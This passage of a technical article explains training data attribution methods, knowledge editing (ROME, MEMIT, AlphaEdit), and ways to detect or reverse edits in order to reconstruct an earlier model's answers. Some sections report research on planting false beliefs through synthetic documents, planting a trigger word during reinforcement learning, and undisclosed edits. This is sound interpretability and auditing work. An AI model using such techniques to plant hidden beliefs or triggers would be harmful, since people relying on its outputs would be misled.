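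SGD-influence estimates this effect without a second run. It is named after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, which at each step subtracts the batch's gradient times a learning rate η. The derivation follows the imaginary run forward:

1. Skipping z at step s leaves the weights displaced by Δ = η(s)∇L(z, θ(s)), the movement that z would have caused, with its sign reversed.
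2. At the next step, the gradient at the displaced weights differs from the original one by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian for that step's batch. The displacement therefore becomes Δ − ηHΔ, or (I − ηH)Δ, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Every later step multiplies the displacement by its own factor of this kind.
4. Multiplying what remains at step T by the gradient of the loss on the answer gives the estimated effect:

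effect of z ≈ η(s) ∇L(a, θ(T))ᵀ [I − η(T−1)H(T−1)] … [I − η(s+1)H(s+1)] ∇L(z, θ(s))

The rightmost factor is the gradient of the loss on z at the step that trained on it. That step moved the weights in the opposite direction, so skipping z shifts them along the gradient, and η(s) scales the shift. Each bracket shows how one later step shrinks, enlarges or turns this shift. The gradient on the left measures how much the remaining shift affects this answer.

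### Stopping the calculation at the original model

To explain A's answer, the investigator should set T to the step at which the developer saved A, even if training continued after that, and compute the answer's gradient at A's weights. The formula then excludes later training, which could not have affected an answer that A had already given.

The one-weight model from the previous section shows how much this matters. Its Hessian is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.01 every later step keeps 99 per cent of an example's effect. After 100 steps, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37 per cent remains, and after 500 steps only 0.7 per cent. Suppose the same rate applied to A at step 470,000 and to B at step 470,400, and that two articles naming Scholz as chancellor each gave the weights an equally strong push:

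| When the model read the article | Effect remaining in A | Effect remaining in B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 469,900 | 37% | 0.7% |
| Step 470,300 | None, since A never read it | 37% |

An investigator who continued the calculation to B would score the later article about 56 times as high as the earlier one, even though only the earlier one could have contributed to A's answer. Data that decided the original answer can therefore have almost no detectable influence on the later model.

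In real networks, the effect of old data decays at different rates in different directions of parameter space. In a direction where the loss curves a hundred times less, 500 steps would remove only about 5 per cent of the effect. The effect can even grow in directions where the loss curves downwards.

Wang and colleagues ran this calculation up to intermediate checkpoints. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles in three passes and looked for the training passages with the most influence on a text about a military video game. The text was in the training data, so it should have ranked first. It did after the second and third passes, but after the first pass a passage about the history of war ranked higher. An investigator who used the final checkpoint to explain an answer given after the first pass would have named the wrong passage as the most influential.

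### What TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC store and compute

Few developers keep the gradients for every example at every step, so practical methods make do with less. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, needs only a few saved checkpoints, their learning rates and the training examples. *TAROT* (2024) gives its formula, in which c runs over the checkpoints:

score of z = sum over c of η(c) ∇L(a, θ(c)) · ∇L(z, θ(c))

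Each term estimates how much one training step on z would lower the loss on the answer at that checkpoint. TracIn leaves out all the brackets in the longer formula, so an effect that later training erased still counts in full. It would score the article from step 469,900 as if all of its effect, rather than 37 per cent, had survived in A.

SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), adds the later steps back in simplified form. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the learning rate and the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one. It needs only a handful of checkpoints to estimate these averages. With learning rate η and constant curvature h, a segment of K steps multiplies an effect by (1 − ηh)ᴷ, which is close to e^(−ηhK), so SOURCE doesn't have to go through the steps one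 by one.

SOURCE estimates the average effect of removing a document from a segment of training, so an investigator doesn't need to know exactly when the document appeared. It can also treat pretraining and post-training as separate segments. An investigator could therefore estimate how much of a news article's effect survived the training that turned the base model into an assistant, which Grosse and colleagues' study of pretrained models could not show. However, the averages hide any abrupt change within a segment.

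*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes neither simplification. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates exactly how the answer's loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. The calculation starts from the gradient of the answer's loss at the final step. It then loads the previous step's model weights, optimizer state and batch, works out how much each example in the batch contributed, and repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the start of training. The only approximation is using the response to a tiny change to predict the effect of removing an example completely.

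In one test, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B on sample instructions, training only a small set of added weights. They repeated the training, each time leaving out a different random 1 per cent of the examples. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while the two older methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell when they removed as much as 20 per cent, because the effect of removing that many examples is no longer close to linear.

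MAGIC also requires training to be smooth: small changes in the example weights must not make the results jump. Standard training often isn't smooth. Starting the calculation a few hundred steps into the run usually fixes this, but then the earliest data can't be scored.

### How closely the estimates match retraining

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the step-by-step formula on single examples. They trained a model, removed one example from one step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the actual change in loss with the formula's estimate.

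They found that the largest avoidable error came from the optimizer. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train almost all modern language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for every weight. Removing an example therefore changes the averages as well as the weights, and those changes carry over into later steps. Their corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks the weights and both averages. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and real effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

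| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

If the effects roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.734 means the method puts two examples in the right order about 77 per cent of the time. At 0.276 the figure is about 59 per cent, which is not much better than chance.

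These correlations are not comparable with MAGIC's 0.97, which concerns the removal of many examples at once. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC.

Most of the remaining error comes from approximating each step as linear. In experiments on small image classifiers, this error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps move the weights further from the point where the approximation fits. It also grew with the number of steps left in the run, because the errors add up. For examples used just before the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates.

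Stopping at A is therefore both more accurate and more relevant, since every additional step towards B would add error. The scores are also more trustworthy for documents A was trained on shortly before the developer saved it than for those from early in pretraining.

The tests used very short runs. The language models trained on 512 or 1,024 examples, which is fewer than 100 steps at the batch sizes Deng and colleagues report. The correlations were calculated from 50 removed examples per setting. If errors keep accumulating, estimates could be much worse over the hundreds of thousands of steps in a pretraining run, but nobody has compared them with retraining at that length.

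### When two runs on the same data differ

Developers usually start training from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs on the same documents produce different models. Even runs with the same starting weights and data order can diverge, as they did when Nadkarni and colleagues repeated part of a training run from one checkpoint.

Comparing one run with an article to one run without it may therefore measure mostly chance. Suppose that removing the article lowers the probability of "Scholz" by 0.001 on average, and that the standard deviation of this probability between runs is 0.05. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the developer would need about 20,000 runs with the article and 20,000 without it.

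Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, respond by changing the question. They treat training as drawing one model at random from all those that the data could have produced, and ask how removing an example would change that whole distribution. On this view, the leave-one-out effect is well defined but hard to see in one pair of runs. The procedure is:

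1. Train several models on all the data, with different random choices.
2. For each one, use its trajectory to estimate how its answer would change without the example.
3. Compare the distribution of original answers with the distribution of adjusted ones.

We can compare the averages, variances or shapes of the two distributions, and each comparison can identify different examples as influential. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another barely changed the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. If removing an article had the second effect on models like A, the average probability of "Scholz" would stay about the same, but A's own answer would have depended more on chance.

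Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that, if training continues long enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the trajectory estimate approaches the ordinary influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. When they tested this on a network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the two estimates had a correlation of about 90 per cent late in training. The proof helps explain why influence functions work at all in neural networks, but it doesn't justify using them on a language model whose training stopped early. The experiments used only small networks and simple data, such as handwritten digits.

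Ilyas and Engstrom instead study one particular model and remove the randomness of training by fixing the starting weights and the data order. Their version is closer to what an investigator of A's answer wants to know, because the user received the answer from A, not from an average of possible models. The distributional version is better for deciding whether the developer should have expected such an answer. It is also less sensitive to the accidents of a single run, in which skipping almost any document might change a close choice between Merz and Scholz.

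Large developers rarely pretrain the same model twice, so they usually have only one sample from the distribution of possible training outcomes. Repeating only the post-training ten or twenty times would be more realistic.

### Storage, computing costs and scale

Using the formula directly would require the weights at every step. For a model with one billion weights at two bytes each, saving the weights from 470,000 steps would take 940 terabytes, not counting the optimizer state or the gradients of individual examples.

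Wang and colleagues reduce this by compressing each example's gradient to about a thousand numbers. They then work backwards through the run and store one such list, called a data value embedding, for each example. To score all the examples for a new answer, the investigator multiplies each embedding by the answer's compressed gradient. The embeddings for Pythia-410M and 1 per cent of the Pile took up 171 gigabytes. At that rate, the whole Pile would need about 17 terabytes, which a large developer could easily store. An efficient version of the influence function needed almost the same storage as the embeddings but took about 16 times as long to compute. AdamW-influence takes about three times the working memory and computation of the SGD version.

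*GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to select training data for robots, explains that a simple implementation would save the model after every training step and go through the copies in reverse. To save storage, MAGIC instead uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps a few saved states and recomputes the others as needed. (The name refers to repeating training steps, not to replaying an answer through A.) The number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, attributing one answer takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. That is feasible for a small fine-tuning run but not for the pretraining of a commercial model.

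An investigator would often want scores for more than one answer, such as the answers to several wordings of the chancellor question. One backward pass can handle any weighted combination of the answers' losses, so the difference between the losses on "Merz" and "Scholz" needs only one pass, the same as either name alone. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to estimate scores for many separate answers with fewer passes than answers. The largest language model in the paper had 92 million parameters.

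Outside reinforcement learning, the largest models in this work have about two billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom's test and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced REPLAY, both used models of that size. Software for larger models is becoming available. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a library that records the gradients of individual examples during ordinary training and includes AdamW-influence. They also ran attribution on a model with 110 billion parameters, but only with methods that use a single set of weights and on only 512 training sequences.

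If the developer of A recorded no gradients, someone would have to repeat the training from saved checkpoints to recover them. The repeated run would differ slightly from the one that produced A.

### When the model writes its own training text

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it wrote itself. Removing one response therefore changes both the weights and the rest of the training data, because the changed model would have written different responses in later rounds.

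*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two ways to measure how removing a training example would change the final model. One keeps the later responses as logged, and the other lets the changed model write new ones. The two measurements agree when the data are fixed, but can have opposite signs when the model's responses become its later training data. Suppose a grader wrongly rewards one early answer of "Scholz". With the later responses fixed, removing that answer makes the final model less likely to say Scholz. But the reward may also have led the model to say Scholz more often in later rounds, where a corrected grader penalised it heavily. Without the early reward, the model would have received fewer penalties, and the final model might say Scholz more.

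Rege proved that the training log does not in general contain enough information to answer the question about new responses. It can be enough when the model affects its later data only through choices whose probabilities are known. Training on a fixed list of questions with a fixed grader would roughly meet that condition if the developer logged the probability of every response.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended the step-by-step formula in *RL-IF* with a term for the change in later responses. In tests on two simulated walking robots over two rounds of training, the estimates had rank correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the new term made almost no difference, which suggests that the change in later responses is small over two rounds, though it could build up over hundreds. They also used a version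 of the method to discard harmful training responses while making a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic, and training reached the same results more than three times as fast. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters responses for language models in a similar way. Faster training shows that the scores are useful for selecting data, but not that they identify which responses caused a particular behaviour.

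*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested identification directly by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was first shown ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". Then, early in reinforcement learning, some responses containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. A closely matched earlier experiment had shown that such boosted responses were a real cause of the behaviour, since removing them and retraining weakened it in all three runs, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

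The attribution methods, which included TracIn but not AdamW-influence or MAGIC, mostly detected which training steps changed the model at all. About 40 per cent of the responses they ranked highest were boosted ones, against 9 per cent by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Among the steps that did change the model, the methods could not pick out the boosted responses better than chance.

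Nautiyal then scored each response separately, using newly generated responses because the training logs had not kept the originals. The results changed from run to run, and one model's results also changed when it generated a fresh set of responses. Training varied just as much. With identical settings, the three final models gave the planted reply in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of tests.

If reinforcement learning taught A to follow a handbook over its own information, these methods would probably not find the responses responsible. A narrower measurement, the gradient of the planted word at the place where it occurred in a response, was more consistent and pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. Over a whole response, the other words obscured that signal.

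## Knowledge editing: side effects and attempts to undo an edit

All the attribution methods above need A's weights or records of its training. If only B survives, the investigator has to look for traces of A in weights that someone has since changed. A knowledge edit is the easiest such change to analyse, because a formula produces it and it usually alters only a few weight matrices. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find and undo edits. Its opening example is an edit that makes a model complete "The chancellor of Germany is" with Merz instead of Scholz.

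### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite a fact

Each layer of a language model contains a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its last step multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix W and adds the result to the model's activations. Editing methods treat the incoming list as a key, which represents a subject such as Germany, and the outgoing list as a value, which carries information about that subject. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes one such matrix:

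1. Record the key k* that the MLP receives at the last token of the subject.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Merz" when it replaces the current value, Wk*.
3. Estimate the key covariance C, the average of kkᵀ over the keys k that occur in ordinary text.
4. Replace W with W′:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The term v* − Wk* is the change in output required for the edited key, and the rest of the formula determines how much of that change applies to every other key. The added matrix has rank one, so it shifts all outputs along a single direction, by an amount that depends on the key.

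Suppose W and C are both the two-by-two identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged before the edit. To give the key (1, 0) the new value (0, 1), the edit must add (−1, 1) to its current value. With this C, the edit also adds (−1, 1) times a key's first entry to the value of every other key. The value for a neighbouring key (0.8, 0.6), which might represent Austria, therefore changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), although the edit was not meant to change anything about Austria.

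MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change so that it does not affect the keys of a sample of facts that should stay the same. In the example, only one rank-one change edits (1, 0) without affecting (0.8, 0.6). The table compares it with ROME's change.

| Key | Original value | After ROME | After an edit that protects (0.8, 0.6) |
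|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) |

Protecting the second key disturbs the third, which ROME had left unchanged. Real matrices have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to protect other facts. But AlphaEdit still protects only the keys in its sample and similar ones.

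### What an edit changes besides its target

*SCAN* (2026) defines the four measures researchers usually use to judge edits. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the edited question, and generality is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. General ability is its score on broad tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

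These measures can miss facts that depend on the edited one. If the capital of France became Lyon, many other answers would have to change too, but *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) points out that ROME and MEMIT fail to carry an edit over to related facts. After the edit from Scholz to Merz, B might name Merz as chancellor and still place the chancellor in the Social Democratic Party, to which Scholz belongs. An investigator who has only B could conclude that A had confused the two men. But an investigator who knows about the edit can use the leftover answer about the party as a trace of A.

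Edits can also damage answers on unrelated subjects. Holmov and colleagues measured this damage as perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. After a single ROME edit, the perplexity of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text rose from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and in extreme cases it exceeded one million. ROME did far less damage to two newer models, and 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity only to 17.9. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that small shifts in the probabilities of other answers may add up over many edits. So if B names the wrong chancellor of Austria, editing may have introduced the mistake, and A may have known the right name.

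After many edits, a model can lose most of its general ability. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits, one after another or in batches, to models of about seven billion parameters. Three of the five combinations of model and method, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 and MEMIT on Mistral, fell to between 21 and 28 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. The edits still tested as completely successful, and locality looked normal. If B were damaged like this, it would fail questions that A had answered easily, so its failures would be almost no evidence about A.

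Anand also found harm that MMLU doesn't detect. The experiment used 174 facts that nobody had edited and that the original Qwen model answered confidently. For each one, Anand placed a passage in the context that supported or contradicted the model's answer, and computed:

M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A cautious form of fine-tuning on the 1,000 edits left the MMLU score unchanged at 62.75 per cent. But when passages made false claims, M varied 36 per cent less from fact to fact, and the size of M predicted less reliably whether the model was right. A random weight change of the same size had almost no such effect. In a test with retrieved documents, some of them outdated or misleading, accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent to 47.1 after the cautious fine-tuning and to 45.4 after MEMIT. The fine-tuned model had become more likely to keep its own answer, while the MEMIT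 model had become more likely to accept the passage.

This matters if A was following the 2024 handbook. An investigator who runs the June conversation on B could see B ignore the handbook where A followed it, or the reverse, even if none of the edits concerned Germany. A list of the edits wouldn't be enough to correct for this. When Anand made the same 1,000 edits to Mistral in three different orders, the measured harm varied more than threefold.

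*MedKIT* (2026) likewise found that AlphaEdit and MEMIT caused the greatest losses outside the subject area of the edits, including losses in factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual tasks. Supplying new facts through retrieved documents avoids these losses.

### How deeply a model adopts an inserted fact

A model may repeat an inserted fact without treating it like the rest of its knowledge. In October 2025, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed measuring this as depth of belief, with three groups of tests:

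- Generality. The model should use the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. If it had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for instance, it had to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness. The fact should survive a warning that the model's training included something false, a request to find errors in a text that assumes the fact, and a four-turn debate with another model.
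- Internal representation. A truth probe should classify the fact as true.

They used three methods to try to insert 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. For prompting, they wrote 20 system prompts per fact and kept the most convincing one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the story behind each fact into single-sentence claims. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

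AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often inserting one consequence of a fact without the rest. When prompted with the facts, the model used most of them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents usually passed both kinds of test, and up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning hardly weakened their beliefs. This training worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but still identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

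A standard truth probe classified most facts inserted by prompting or synthetic documents as true and the facts they replaced as false. Since the model readily abandoned the prompted facts, the probe was probably responding partly to claims in the context. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B specifically to separate inserted false facts from true ones. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

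The more deeply B has adopted a new fact, the less an investigator is likely to learn about A by questioning B. After an AlphaEdit edit, challenging B's answer might be enough to bring back "Scholz". But if B was trained on thousands of documents about Merz's government, it would probably keep answering "Merz" when challenged, and a probe would probably classify the statement that Scholz is chancellor as false, even if A had firmly believed it.

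### Why the edited weights do not determine the original ones

Even a complete description of an edit may not be enough to reverse it, because ROME overwrites the old value for the edited key. In the two-by-two example, the original matrix was the identity, and the edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). A different original that returned (5, 7) for the key (1, 0), but was otherwise the same, would have produced the same W′.

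Rearranging the formula shows that this is true in general. With q = C⁻¹k*/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), it becomes:

W′ = W (I − k*qᵀ) + v*qᵀ

Because (I − k*qᵀ)k* is zero, the old value Wk* drops out. An investigator who knows k*, v* and C can work out what the original matrix returned for keys that don't overlap with the edit, but not what it returned for Germany. The search for v* usually starts from the old value, so v* may retain a trace of it, but v* alone doesn't show which part is old.

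Without the details of the edit, there are many more candidates for the original matrix, because subtracting any rank-one matrix from W′ gives one. Choosing between them requires some assumption about what unedited weights look like.

### Finding signs of an edit

Edited matrices can look abnormal. Youssef and colleagues found that in the two older models they examined, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a ROME edit pushed most rows of the matrix in the same direction and made them much more alike. In Llama 3, the edit pushed about half the rows in one direction and half in the opposite direction, and this increase in similarity disappeared.

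Youssef and colleagues also trained a tool, EditScope, to read the new answer from an edited matrix. They inserted edited matrices into the model one at a time, gave it the same meaningless input each time, and adjusted the weights of another part of the model until it produced each edit's new answer. After training on 600 matrices, EditScope identified the answer in 91 to 99 per cent of new ROME edits, depending on the model, but in less than 3 per cent of AlphaEdit edits.

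For the chancellor edit, EditScope would return "Merz", the answer B already gives when asked, though it could still alert an investigator to an undisclosed edit. However, the researchers made the 600 training matrices by editing the original model, so an investigator without A would need a close substitute, and they did not test one.

### Removing the largest components

Reversal can often work despite the missing information because an edit tends to be unusually strong. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components, ordered by strength:

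W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. If the edit is much stronger than anything else in the matrix, the first component will be almost identical to the edit. Youssef and colleagues therefore deleted the first *k* components and kept the rest, which requires no information about the edit.

Suppose the original weight matrix is an identity matrix with 1,000 rows, and an edit adds a component of strength 30 that maps one direction, the edited key, onto a perpendicular one. The edited matrix has one singular value of about 30, 998 of exactly 1 and one of about 0.03. Deleting the component with the largest singular value removes the edit and leaves 998 directions exactly as they were. But the repaired matrix maps the edited key to almost zero, whereas the original mapped it to itself. The old value is still missing, so if the model gives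 its old answer again, that answer must come from other weights.

Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits per model. The table shows how often the repaired model's next token matched the original model's, and how often the repaired model still gave the edited answer.

| Model | Match, k = 1 | Match, best k | Match, k = 15 | Edited answer, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 1.0% |
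| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 62.6% | 24.5% |

The researchers chose the best *k* by comparing results with the original model's outputs, which an investigator wouldn't have. This hardly matters for ROME, since using *k* = 15 for every model lowers the match by at most 1.3 percentage points. It matters far more when the editing method is unknown. With MEND, a method in which a second network computes the edit, the match on GPT-J was 71 per cent at *k* = 1 and 11 per cent at *k* = 2. AlphaEdit's changes lie among weaker components, so the best result for Llama 3, 64 per cent, required deleting 2,162 components, more than half of those in each edited matrix. For single MEMIT edits, the best match was 55 per cent on Qwen2.5 and 75 per cent on Mistral.

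A repaired model can also match the original's next token without recovering a fact. The original and repaired GPT-2 XL both completed "The Evaporators was created in the country of" with "the same name, and", which counts as a success although neither completion includes a country. Llama 3 originally had Tim Tebow playing "for the New York Mets", and after the repair it had him playing "for the New York Jets", which begins with the same token. Some failures would be more misleading because the repaired model gives an answer that neither earlier version gave. For Doug Paisley's citizenship, the original Llama 3 output Canada, the edited model output Belgium, and the repaired model output the United States.

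### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues looked for weights that all edits rely on. They trained a single mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero, so that the original answer becomes more probable than the edited one. They trained it on 3,000 edits with known original answers, using an additional loss term to keep the outputs close to the original model's. The mask removed 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the weights in one layer, depending on the model and editing method.

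The mask made the original answer more probable than the edited one for 68 to 82 per cent of the edits it had not been trained on, and the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's for 60 to 78 per cent. The mask can't contain the original answers for those edits, so the edited model must have retained information about many of the original facts.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of erasing them. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger than normal. Later layers relied heavily on this signal through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, while their MLPs still processed the original fact much as before. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. Their conclusion is compatible with the algebra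 above, because the edited matrix can lose its old value for Germany while other layers still hold enough information to produce "Scholz".

### Reversing only some of the edits

A developer may have made hundreds of edits, and undoing all of them would also remove corrections that the investigator wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore shrinks individual entries within the strongest components instead of deleting whole components. The method chooses the entries by training the model to match, for the selected facts only, its outputs after complete removal of the strongest components. It doesn't need the original model, but the investigator has to know which facts to reverse, and the result can only be about as good as complete removal.

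They made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them. On CounterFact, a standard collection of facts with false replacements, the edited model's next token for the reversed facts matched the original model's in 50 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and editing method. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, 96 per cent of the reversed facts matched the original model and 74 per cent of the other edits stayed as they were. With MEMIT on Llama 3, 59 per cent of the reversed facts matched and 55 per cent of the other edits stayed.

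Some of those matches existed before any reversal. Jiang and colleagues tested with reworded prompts, on which the edited models already agreed with the original model in 18 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with at most 7 per cent on the exact prompts used in editing. Some of the difference probably comes from common words such as "the", but it suggests an easy first step. Before altering any weights, the investigator can ask B about the chancellor in many different wordings and see whether "Scholz" appears.

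### Recovering old answers through the prompt

Baser and colleagues change only the input to the edited model, not its weights. Their method, MEMENTO, places 16 learned vectors before the question. Each vector is a list of numbers like those the model uses to represent tokens, but it doesn't correspond to an actual word. The researchers trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts to make the original answer likely and the edited one less likely, to match the original model's predictions, and to affect unrelated text as little as possible.

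They then tested the vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. The top prediction matched the original model's for 80 per cent of these facts, averaged over three models and five editing methods, compared with about 73 per cent for Holmov and colleagues' mask. Vectors trained on one editing method recovered 74 to 83 per cent of the original predictions when tested on the other methods, so an investigator wouldn't need to know which method the developer had used.

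A version made of 16 ordinary text tokens recovered 49 per cent. An auditor can paste this text into any chat window, but finding it required access to the model's weights.

It is still unclear how the vectors work. They weakened the MEMIT change inside the network by 64 to 87 per cent, but by a similar amount whether or not they recovered the original fact. The weakening alone therefore doesn't explain why only some old answers return.

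### What a recovered answer shows about the original model

Anyone who still has A can simply ask it, so these tools are needed only when A is unavailable, yet their training used A's answers. MEMENTO, however, can work with less than its full training procedure. When Baser and colleagues left out the comparison with the original model's predictions, recovery of MEMIT edits was still 76 to 83 per cent, compared with 79 to 84 per cent for the full version. A developer that had deleted A but kept its logs might therefore train the vectors on a thousand recorded answers to questions whose answers it later edited.

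A more serious problem is that MEMENTO also draws out facts that the original model would not have stated. The gain in recall mentioned in the first section, from an average of 35.8 to 55.1 per cent, came from using these vectors on unedited models. At least 19.3 of those 55.1 percentage points, or 35 per cent of the correct answers, were therefore ones the models did not give to a plain question, and the share is higher if the vectors also made some correct answers wrong. In edited models, the vectors made the original answer more probable on average than it had been before the edit. A recovered answer is evidence that A had encoded a fact, but weaker evidence that an ordinary user could have got that fact from A.

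Training may also have produced vectors that elicit true answers rather than old ones. CounterFact edits replace a true answer with a false one, so the old answer in the training data is also the true one. The chancellor edit instead replaces an outdated answer with a correct one. Vectors that elicit the truth would leave "Merz" in place, and the investigator might wrongly infer that A would have given that answer. Holmov and colleagues' mask has the same weakness because it was also trained on CounterFact. Deleting the strongest components avoids the problem because it involves no training on answers.

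If reversal worked, it would return "Scholz", which the transcript already records. Reversal would be more useful for questions that nobody asked A in June, such as whether Merz had won the February election. But the deleted components might also contain information about Merz that A already had, so even if the repaired B has no information about him, A may have had some.

The investigator can use the developer's logs to test a recovery tool before relying on it. This involves setting aside questions that A answered wrongly and the developer later corrected, training the tool on other logged answers, and then running it on the questions set aside. The tool is recovering the earlier model if it reproduces A's mistakes. If it mostly gives the right answers instead, it is more reliable for finding the correct answer than for finding what A would have said.

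## What ordinary further training leaves of earlier knowledge

Unlike a knowledge edit, ordinary further training changes nearly every weight in a model, over thousands of steps. If only B survives, it will probably still give many of the facts that A had encoded. Each of the others is in one of three states:

- Erased. B's weights no longer hold the fact.
- Hidden. B's weights still hold it, but B doesn't produce it when asked.
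- Replaced. B gives a newer answer, although it may still hold the old one.

The chancellor's name is a replaced fact. B answers Merz, and will probably answer Scholz if asked who was chancellor in January 2025. Neither answer shows what A had encoded in June, because B could have learned both from text published since then. An investigator can search B's weights for traces of what A knew, but a gap in A's knowledge, such as never having read that Merz took office, would have left no trace.

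### How many answers change

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* continued training six open models on web pages crawled after each model's training cutoff. It then tested them with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the news. The table covers events from before the cutoff, which the original models could have known about. "Gained" is the percentage of questions that went from wrong to right, and "lost" is the percentage that went from right to wrong.

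| Model | True or false: gained | True or false: lost | Multiple choice: gained | Multiple choice: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Some of the changes on the true-or-false questions are probably luck, since a model that guessed both times would gain right answers on 25 per cent of them and lose right answers on another 25 per cent. But across 191 combinations of model and training settings, gains and losses rose together. A model lost about 0.6 right answers for each additional one it gained, and no setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

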